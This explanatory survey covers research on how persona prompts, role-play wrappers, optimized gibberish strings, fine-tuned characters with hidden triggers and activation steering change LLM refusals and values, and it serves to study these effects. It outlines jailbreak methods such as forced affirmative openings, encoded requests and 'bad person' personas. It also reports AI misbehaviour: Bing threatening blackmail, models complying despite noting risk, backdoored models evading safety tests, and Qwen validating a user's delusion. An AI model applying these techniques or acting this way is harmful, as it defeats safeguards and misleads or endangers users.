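# How role-play prompts and adversarial strings change the alignment of language models

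## What are role-play prompts and adversarial strings, and what can they change?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its answers depend on the parameters its developer set during training and on the prompt, the text it receives when used. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. But a model may refuse a request under one prompt and answer it under another, and its position on a moral or political question may also change with the prompt. Much research has examined two ways to cause such changes deliberately. A role-play prompt tells the model to answer as a given character, profession or kind of person. An adversarial string is a sequence of characters, often unreadable, that a search procedure selects for its effect on the answer.

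### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software around it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If p is the prompt and d an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

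P(d | p) = P(d₁ | p) × P(d₂ | p, d₁) × … × P(dₙ | p, d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the entire prompt, so a change anywhere in the prompt can shift all of them. Each factor also depends on the answer so far, so the model continues from the opening of its answer just as it continues from the user's words.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model completes documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's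 name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model example requests with good answers. Preference fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly and less likely to give the kinds they dislike. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of preference fine-tuning, and one of its early uses was to make models harmless as well as helpful. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Desired behaviors*, a history of alignment as an ethical principle, cites OpenAI researchers who justified such training in 2022 on the grounds that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully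 and safely.

A post-trained model still predicts tokens. Post-training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, but it does not add a separate rule that blocks the request. Providers can also add filters, which work separately from the model.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

The company that runs a chat application writes a system prompt with standing instructions, the user writes a message, and there may be earlier turns. The model takes a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template joins these pieces and uses special tokens to mark where each one begins and ends and whose turn it is. On a cooking site, the sequence might hold a marker for the system role, the instruction to use metric units, a marker for the user, a question about boiling eggs, and the assistant-start tokens, after which the model begins its answer.

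Each developer chooses its own markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different token sequences for the same role in different model families. Some templates lack a role altogether. Gemma 2 9B's template has no place for a system prompt, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran that model without one, but gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B a system prompt asking for safe and honest answers. A comparison of the three models is therefore also partly a comparison of different inputs.

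A model has to learn what the role markers mean. In a training exercise that Lambert describes, a small base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of instruction fine-tuning, it answers concisely and stops. Training also determines how much priority, if any, a model gives the system prompt over the user's message. The model receives both as tokens in one sequence, along with any persona or string of odd characters they contain.

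### Meaning and measured effect

Suppose a user writes: "You are a ship's cook in 1850. How should I store potatoes?" The answer will probably involve barrels and damp holds, whereas the question alone would have led to advice about a cool cupboard. That first sentence is a persona prompt. It works through its meaning, and a reader can guess roughly how it will change the answer. A role-play wrapper is more elaborate and surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions about the form of the response.

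To make an adversarial string, by contrast, someone chooses the effect the prompt should have, measures how well a candidate string achieves it, and has a program alter the tokens until the measurement improves. The resulting string need not make sense. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with everyday requests in *Prompts have evil twins*. They collected 100 outputs that a model produced from an ordinary prompt p*, then searched for another prompt p that made those outputs as probable as possible. They measured the distance between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) over outputs d of the original prompt. It is zero when both prompts give identical distributions of answers.

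For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the same 100 outputs and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, a sensible question about aerating soil in a garden, had a distance of 19.4, so by this measure the garbled string was a much closer substitute. The string keeps the words "aerate soil", and a garbled prompt about star formation similarly kept the word "stars". But the odd fragments matter too, because replacing tokens at random did more damage to the garbled prompts than to the originals.

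The strings were found using Vicuna, an open model, but they also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating for faithfulness to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models are old, and GPT-4's ratings are a rough measure. Still, *RLPrompt* (2022) had already found that prompts optimised for ordinary language tasks were often gibberish and kept much of their effect on other models. Language models seem to be sensitive to unreadable text in general, whether or not the request is harmful. Melamed and colleagues borrowed their search algorithm from Zou and colleagues, who had built it to overcome refusals, and *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) notes that jailbreaking has been a common use of such methods.

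### Refusals and expressed values

The word "alignment" has several meanings, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites Kirk and colleagues' complaint that it lacks a shared definition. In the narrow sense, it means that the model refuses harmful requests and does not produce harmful content. A prompt that defeats the training behind this behavior is called a jailbreak. A model's expressed values, the moral, political or cultural positions that its answers state or imply, are a separate matter. People disagree about whose values a model ought to express, so there is no agreed standard for a prompt to defeat.

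A persona can change a model's opinions without breaking its safeguards. A model asked to answer as a trade union organiser may well argue for a higher minimum wage, and the same model asked to answer as the owner of a small restaurant may argue against one. If it would decline to help either of them forge a payslip, its safeguards are intact. Equally, a string that extracts a forbidden answer is no evidence that the model's opinions on taxation have changed.

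Published success rates sometimes count answers that the model's usage policy allows. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark on which Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the forbidden category "political activities". They judged that complying with only one of the category's ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven requests were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a high success rate in this category mostly shows that the models will discuss politics.

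Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) examined another ability, noticing when a human value is at stake, in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*. They gave seven scenarios to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three handled direct questions about dignity well but mostly failed when the issue was implicit. In one scenario, a wealthy family at a picnic has two servants take turns holding up a canopy in place of a missing pole. When the user asked how often the servants should swap, ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a timetable.

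Khamassi and colleagues name two things known to change a model's answers: asking it to play a role and adding strings of characters, which can serve as an attack on its alignment. They left the systematic study of prompting to future work. Their one small test added an instruction to reason in an internal monologue before answering, which helped only ChatGPT on the canopy question. Gemini gave three distinct kinds of answer when the identical canopy question was repeated, so future studies need repeated runs to avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect of the role or string. The effects of roles and strings are also separate questions, because the work they cite on roles concerns the stability of expressed values, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires, while the work on strings concerns refusals.

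### Why refusal training can fail

The most widely used explanation for failed refusals comes from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They offered two hypotheses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety testing. They labelled each reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but did not grade the answers for accuracy.

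Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can add to a harmful request the harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply with an enthusiastic yes. Developers train the model to follow such instructions, and once the reply begins this way, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests with this instruction, and 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting instead. The difference supports the hypothesis, but it amounts to seven answers against two, and Claude v1.3 refused every request under both versions.

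Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, while the examples that teach refusal are fewer and more conventional. A model may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse one in that form. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests as strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and most of its other replies were unclear because it could not decode the text.

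Wei and colleagues classified the role-play prompts of the time mainly as examples of competing objectives, since these prompts rely on detailed instructions about how to play the character. Unreadable strings look more like mismatched generalisation, but this is conjecture because the study did not include any found by automated search.

Wei and colleagues thought that scale alone would not solve the problem. The RLHF objective behind models such as GPT-4 penalises departures from the base model, so there is some trade-off between safety and plausible continuation even during safety training. A more capable model can also interpret more kinds of input, which its safety training must then cover. They acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, because the developers had not published how they trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*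 (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood and the two hypotheses as a prominent explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes the two hypotheses as its starting point.

In a 2023 study, every role-play prompt failed on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. The model even refused a harmless control question inside those prompts. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded. The model's measured resistance therefore depends on whether one counts only the role-play prompts or all the attacks.

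### Attack success rate

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the number of confirmed harmful answers divided by the number of attempts. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model once each and finds five harmful answers, the rate is 5%. The tester could instead send each request ten times and count it as a success if any of the ten answers is harmful. If every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, the expected rate per request for the same model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rate per attempt is still about 5%, or roughly 50 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts. But if the same five requests always succeed and the other 95 never do, the rate per request stays at 5% however often the tester repeats them.

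Published figures often count requests in this way, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can affect the results. One study had reported 89% for its own method, with 392 answers allowed per request, and 31% for the string search of Zou and colleagues, with only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best attack in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though under a slightly different judge.

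The judge, which may be a person or another model, introduces errors of its own. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, its errors cancel out when 50% of a model's answers are harmful, and it flags 50%. When only 1% are harmful, it flags 10.8%, and nearly all of the answers counted as successful attacks are harmless. The measured rate is therefore less reliable for more robust models unless someone checks the answers.

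The errors may also affect one method more than the other. Judges sometimes count confused or invented answers as successes, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes provoke such answers more often than other attacks do. If so, the same judge could score a string higher than a persona even if both produced the same number of harmful answers.

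## How does giving a model a role change what it will say?

Most chat models can answer as a ship's cook from 1850, though developers are unlikely to have trained them specifically to do so. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explained this ability by treating everything a chat model says as role-play, with the polite assistant that answers by default as one more character.

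### Characters learned from text

A developer can turn a base model, which has had no post-training, into a chatbot by writing a short text that introduces a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, then adding sample dialogue laid out like a play script. The model continues this document as it would any other. Since the document describes a helpful assistant, the most plausible next line is one that such an assistant would speak. The model can write that line because its training text includes novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies, in which many kinds of people speak in many situations.

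The conversation soon becomes longer than the brief introduction. Each new message is added to the document and can extend or override the original description of the character. A user can therefore lead the model into a very different role, deliberately or by accident. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, reported that it had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the rejected lover and the rogue machine are stock characters in fiction. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the model becomes more likely to produce that character's lines.

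The comparison with an actor breaks down in one respect, because an actor knows the part in advance. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it in twenty questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it. The model may choose nothing, and simply produce answers that agree with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits. If the user then has the software regenerate that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. (A model that first records an object in hidden notes avoids this, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge.)

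They argue that roles work in the same way. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. If p is the prompt, d an answer and c a character, one can write this as

P(d | p) = Σ P(c | p) × P(d | p, c), summed over all characters c

The probability that a model gives a certain answer can be calculated by multiplying each character's weight given the prompt by the probability that the character would give that answer, then adding the results. Suppose only two characters fit a conversation, a courteous one with a weight of 95% and a rude one with a weight of 5%, and the rude one is 20 times as likely to use a certain insult. Once the insult has appeared, the rude character's weight rises to (0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95), or about 51%, and more insults become likely. A persona prompt can cause a similar shift in one step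 by naming the character. The formula describes only behavior, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model stores anything like separate characters internally.

### Whose values are they?

Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a jailbreak makes a polite chatbot abusive, the model is playing a different character, not revealing its real self. A base model can play unpleasant characters because it has learned from human writing of every sort. They see no hidden character with plans of its own behind the others, and write that "it is role-play all the way down". The base model has no beliefs or goals, though its characters can appear to have them.

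This view also distinguishes three ways a chatbot can be wrong. If it is making something up, repeated sampling will produce many different answers. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, a model whose training text ended before the 2022 football World Cup final may consistently name France as world champions. If it is playing a deceiver, it will adapt its falsehoods to the listener. As a dishonest car dealer, it would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. These predictions are testable, but Shanahan and colleagues made them in a conceptual argument and ran no experiments.

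The role-play account is much less certain for the models that people use, because Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and called the effect of post-training on their metaphor "unclear". If post-training makes one character dominant in nearly every conversation, the distinction between the model and that character may start to break down. The account therefore leaves open whether a post-trained model has values of its own. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that calling behavior "role-play" doesn't make it harmless, since a model with access to a bank account can send real money while playing a part.

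Some evidence suggests that post-training affects how a model plays roles other than the assistant. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) sorted characters into four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains. Models consistently struggled to play the antagonists, and performance fell disproportionately in highly aligned models. A model's rank on a general chatbot leaderboard poorly predicted how well it played villains. If the assistant were just one role among many, one would expect models to set it aside more easily. These results don't measure safety, however, because a model can play a villain unconvincingly and still give a harmful answer.

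### Toxicity under assigned personas

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) made an early large measurement of how personas change a model's output in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. In March 2023 they used the system prompt to give GPT-3.5 Turbo one of 90 personas: 69 historical figures, 12 common names from six countries and nine plain descriptions such as "a good person". They asked the model for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and had it complete 2,000 unfinished phrases, which together produced more than 500,000 outputs.

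An automatic classifier scored the outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. For remarks, the researchers sampled five answers for each pairing of persona and subject and kept the highest score. The model sometimes declined and sometimes complied with the same request for something toxic, so they also estimated how often it would respond.

| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Probability of responding | Toxicity of completed phrases |
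|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The bad, nasty and terrible personas raised the toxicity of remarks nearly sixfold and almost eliminated refusals. With the persona "a normal person", the model responded about three times as often as it did without a persona, but its remarks were hardly more toxic. This role seems to have weakened the assistant's habit of refusing without making it much more malicious. That fits the role-play account, since most people in books and on web pages don't refuse requests by saying they are language models.

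Among the historical figures, remarks generated in the role of dictators had the highest average toxicity, at 0.40, and those in the role of businesspeople the lowest, at 0.15. Deshpande and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the model's opinion of the person. The model also invented opinions for real people. In one output, "Steve Jobs" dismissed the European Union as a bureaucratic nightmare.

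Most of the study's analysis used prompts that asked for something bad about the subject, so the scores mainly show how willing the model was to say nasty things when asked. The study also kept only the worst of five answers, which made the model look more toxic than it typically was. It did show that a few words in the system prompt could largely undo one kind of refusal in a widely used product, but it tested a single model that is now more than three years old, so its figures are no guide to current models.

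### The identity of the user

A prompt can also describe the person asking, as when someone says she is a nurse before asking about a drug. *HarmThoughts* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting harmful behavior in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It uses one label for persona adoption, which changes who is speaking, and another for reasoning that justifies an answer by settling on a convenient view of who is asking and why.

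Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tested how the user's apparent identity affected Llama 2 13B Chat. The model refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests, so the researchers had another model reword them to sound less obviously harmful. With no information about the user, Llama answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the 100 reworded requests held out for evaluation.

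Ghandeharioun and colleagues then gave the user a character: curious, altruistic, law-abiding, averse to power, or the opposite of one of these. The control was a person who prefers coffee to tea. One method placed about 100 first-person statements about the user's character before the request. Most of the antisocial characters made the model answer less often, but curiosity was the only prosocial trait that made it answer significantly more often. The statements also tended to make the model refuse the roughly 10% of requests that rewording had made harmless. The researchers speculate that the model distrusts users who vouch for their own good character. A simpler possibility is that a long preamble of personal statements is unusual input, which would also explain refusals regardless of the user's character or the request.

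Their other method, activation steering, changed the model's internal state directly. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for pairs of inputs, one where the user had a trait and one where the user lacked it, and averaged the differences. This average is an activation direction for the trait, which they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state as the model read a request.

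Steering had larger effects than the written statements and mostly left responses to harmless requests unchanged. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised the response rate from 39% to about 52%, a difference of 13 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 35% increase relative to the baseline. Attempts to change refusal directly had smaller effects. An instruction to fulfil requests had almost no effect, and subtracting a direction for refusal raised the response rate by about three percentage points, or 7.7% relative to the baseline.

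To find out why, Ghandeharioun and colleagues transferred the altered internal states into a new prompt that had the model describe the user's motives. When they subtracted the selfish direction, the model described the motives more charitably. For example, it described a request about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help someone relax. When they added the direction, the model was more likely to describe bad motives. This supports the idea that the model answers more readily when its internal state represents the user as well-meaning.

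Beliefs about the user do not fully explain the steering results, however. Subtracting antisocial directions such as "selfish" worked better than adding their opposites, such as "altruistic", though the two should mean much the same thing. The directions came from yes-or-no questions and carried traces of the answer as well as the trait. The selfishness direction was also very similar to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. Subtracting the selfishness direction may therefore have removed some of the refusal signal along with the unfavourable view of the user.

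The outcome measure is also uncertain. A model judged whether each reply began to answer or showed willingness to answer, so a reply could count without containing useful harmful information. Human raters agreed only moderately on the same question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the automatic judge lowered it to 0.378. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so someone typing into a chat service can only use the written method, which was weak here and often counterproductive.

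### Roles that strengthen refusal

In Deshpande and colleagues' results, remarks made in the role of "a good person" were about half as toxic as the default. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report a larger protective effect in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They tested 12 personas on six models, using descriptions of three lengths. Eight personas were experts in fields such as mathematics or writing, and the other four, including a safety monitor, described a way of behaving.

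In one model, the longest safety-monitor description raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak attempts, from 53.2% to 70.9%, leaving about 29% of the attacks unrefused. The shortest version raised it by 8.9 percentage points, about half as much. Some of the attacks were themselves role-play prompts, so the model was given conflicting roles. A persona that made the model more cautious about everything would also raise this refusal rate, so refusals of harmless requests need to be measured too.

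Expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers out of ten, the long descriptions raised scores in five of eight categories, including by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least three with two dice. After it was told to be a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below three, when the only one is a pair of ones.

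Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learned each ability. Tone, format and refusal come from post-training, which also teaches the model to follow persona prompts, so a persona can reinforce them. Factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and they suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. A comparison across models gives this tentative explanation some support, since models with more training to follow system prompts gained more safety from personas and lost more accuracy.

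Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, PRISM, that uses a persona only where it helps. The model writes test questions, answers them with and without a matching persona, and compares the answers. Further training builds the successful persona behavior into a small add-on to the model, and a learned switch turns the add-on off for other questions. They report that PRISM improved safety and preference scores while preserving accuracy.

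Two models trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 refused none of the attacks, whichever persona they had. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning examples, which contained no safety training and had apparently removed the original models' tendency to refuse. A safety monitor persona can strengthen that tendency, but these results suggest that the model must already have it.

### Noting the risk and complying anyway

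The effect of each part of a role-play wrapper depends on which other parts are present. Researchers have also used language models to write such prompts automatically. Role-play prompts may work because the model no longer detects that a request is harmful once it appears inside a story.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering allow a partial check of this explanation. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin et al., 2026) examined role-play jailbreaks and found, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), that models can comply with a harmful request even when they acknowledge the safety risk in their reasoning. In these cases the role has not hidden the danger, or at least has not kept it out of the written reasoning.

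Qin and colleagues describe the problem as moral disengagement, a psychological term for the ways people set aside standards they otherwise accept. For instance, people may tell themselves that they are only following orders or that a good cause justifies the harm. A role can give a model similar justifications, since the character can have a job to do and a reason for doing it. The comparison describes a pattern in the text and does not require the model to have a conscience.

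*HarmThoughts* labels several ways such reasoning can proceed. The model may take on the voice of the requested character or of an expert whose role overrides the usual limits. It may reinterpret the task as harmless, or start from the conclusion that it should comply and work backwards to an account of the user that fits. It may also add a caution after that decision without changing the answer. A monitor that only looked for words about risk would therefore miss some failures, because those words can appear in reasoning that ends in compliance. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of the computation behind an answer, so it cannot by itself establish why a model acknowledged a risk but did not refuse.

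### Training a character into the model

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the prompt or the model's internal state while it ran. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, instead changed models' default character by fine-tuning them. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers that GPT-5 wrote in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic, or prone to confidently making things up. The questions were the same for each character, so the models were learning a way of responding more than a new subject.

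Su and colleagues compared training on the evil character with training on plain incorrect advice. Models trained on the incorrect advice lost accuracy on MMLU but showed almost no malicious intent. Models trained on the evil character kept their accuracy but gave malicious answers, even to questions unrelated to their training. A few thousand answers about health or cars were enough to cause this change, and loss of ability cannot explain it.

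The researchers then wrote prompts whose framing suited each character and tested them with 100 malicious instructions. They counted a success only when the answer contained harmful help that someone could act on. In the original models, these prompts succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. After the corresponding fine-tuning, the same prompts succeeded at much higher rates:

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Inventing |
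|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

Su and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate a disposition the model has learned, which they call its character. They use "persona" for the behavior that a given prompt brings out. Fine-tuning may instead have weakened the models' refusals, which would have made almost any attack work better. The before-and-after figures alone cannot rule this out.

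A further experiment makes it less likely that general weakening is the whole explanation, because the same trained model could refuse reliably in one context and give harmful help in another. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger (a rare word or short phrase) preceded the question and the answer was in character, and 500 with no trigger and a normal answer. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a matching prompt, attacks succeeded 44% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and character.

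Internal measurements were consistent with these results. Successful attacks coincided with strong activity along a direction associated with the evil character, while failed direct requests stayed near the baseline. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they studied only two fairly small models with supervised fine-tuning. An attacker would also need to alter the model's training, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot do. But the trigger experiment matters in practice to anyone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, because the model could refuse at a normal rate in a safety test that never includes the trigger.

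## What happens inside the model when a role overrides a refusal?

A model's written reasoning cannot settle why it acknowledges a risk and complies anyway. Researchers can check more directly in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, by recording and altering their internal states. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach to measure how far a role moves a model from its usual character. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to examine whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when a prompt wraps them in role-play.

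### Activations and directions

A model's activations are the numbers that represent a token at each layer. One can think of each layer's list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of an activation direction as an arrow from the average of one set of points to the average of another.

The projection of an activation h onto a direction v, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how far h lies along the arrow. To calculate it, one multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the projection is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. (This gives a distance only if v has length 1, as it does here.)

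A projection can show that an internal pattern accompanies a behavior, but not that the pattern helps cause it. Steering is a stronger test because if adding v changes the behavior, the direction has some influence on it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this kind of test to identify a direction that strongly affects refusal.

### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they compiled a list of 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would probably answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role.

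A model told to play a ghost may not do so. Lu and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether, in each answer, the model played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying itself as an AI, or did not play it. They discarded the answers without role-play and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the rest, separately for full and partial role-play. A role could produce two of these averages, called role vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors in total. Most of the analysis used the middle layer.

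The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences between these vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for hundreds of role vectors, so the characters seem to differ in a limited number of common ways.

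The main direction ran from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. All three models arranged the roles along it in almost the same way, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair. The next direction was less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama it separated collective beings, such as a hive or a swarm, from individuals, such as a teenager, while in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

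Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant persona, using answers to the same questions with no role assigned. It lay almost at one end of the main direction, only 3% of the full range from the edge. On each of the next nine directions it was at least 27% from either end. The researchers concluded that the main difference between characters is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant, and defined the Assistant Axis as

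v = average activation for the default Assistant − average of all the fully played roles

This arrow is similar to the main direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, because their main directions may not have the Assistant at one end.

The axis is one summary of a model's character, and it depends partly on the roles chosen for the average. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction for the Assistant. It also decomposes activations into separate features. In a group of features linked to narrative, all but two had less than 1% of their activation in the Assistant's answers, compared with an average of 19% in role-play and 76% in stories. Role-play may therefore rely partly on the same mechanisms as storytelling.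 Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines whether the axis has the same geometry and calibration in other languages.

### The Assistant before post-training

The role-play account suggests that the Assistant is a character that models assemble from human writing. If so, some trace of the axis should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Gemma, using answers the post-trained version had written. The main direction was nearly the same in both versions, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. But both had processed identical text, so some similarity was to be expected.

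Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had these continue openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models write more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. When the opening asked for a self-description, the speakers became friendlier and more helpful. The base models had not been trained to be the Assistant, so the direction must already have represented something in them, something like a helpful professional. Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

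### Steering along the axis

Unmodified models usually accept an ordinary professional role without giving up their identity. Asked where it came from while cast as an economist, Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Under the same steering, but cast as a debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Steering tended to produce human identities in Qwen, nonhuman ones in Gemma, and both about equally often in Llama. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

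Lu and colleagues also tested the axis on jailbreaks, using 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. The personas are characters likely to comply with such questions. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without it. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Outright refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, Llama in the role of an eco-extremist had recommended vandalism against polluting businesses, but with steering it recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators.

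Steering away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, so this direction has some causal influence on harmful answers under a persona. These results do not show whether the effect comes from the Assistant's harmlessness or its reluctance to play other characters.

### Persona drift

A model can also leave the Assistant persona during a conversation without being assigned a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To study it, they had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject for every pairing of simulated user and model.

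In coding and writing conversations, the models' activations stayed in the normal range for the Assistant. The activations moved well away from that range when the user disclosed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. In one case, a user who believed he was developing a theory of machine sentience mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen's activations were by then far from the Assistant range, and it responded, "You're not losing touch with reality."

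The models seem to respond mainly to the user's current message, rather than gradually lose their character as the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. A conversation therefore seems to drift when its messages become steadily more unusual. Ordinary requests can reverse the drift. After playing a dealer in inside information, Qwen returned to the Assistant range when the user asked for a series of practical explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, having complied consistently before.

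Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt, so the older explanation that models drift because they pay less and less attention to it does not apply to these conversations. Li and colleagues proposed that explanation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites their finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

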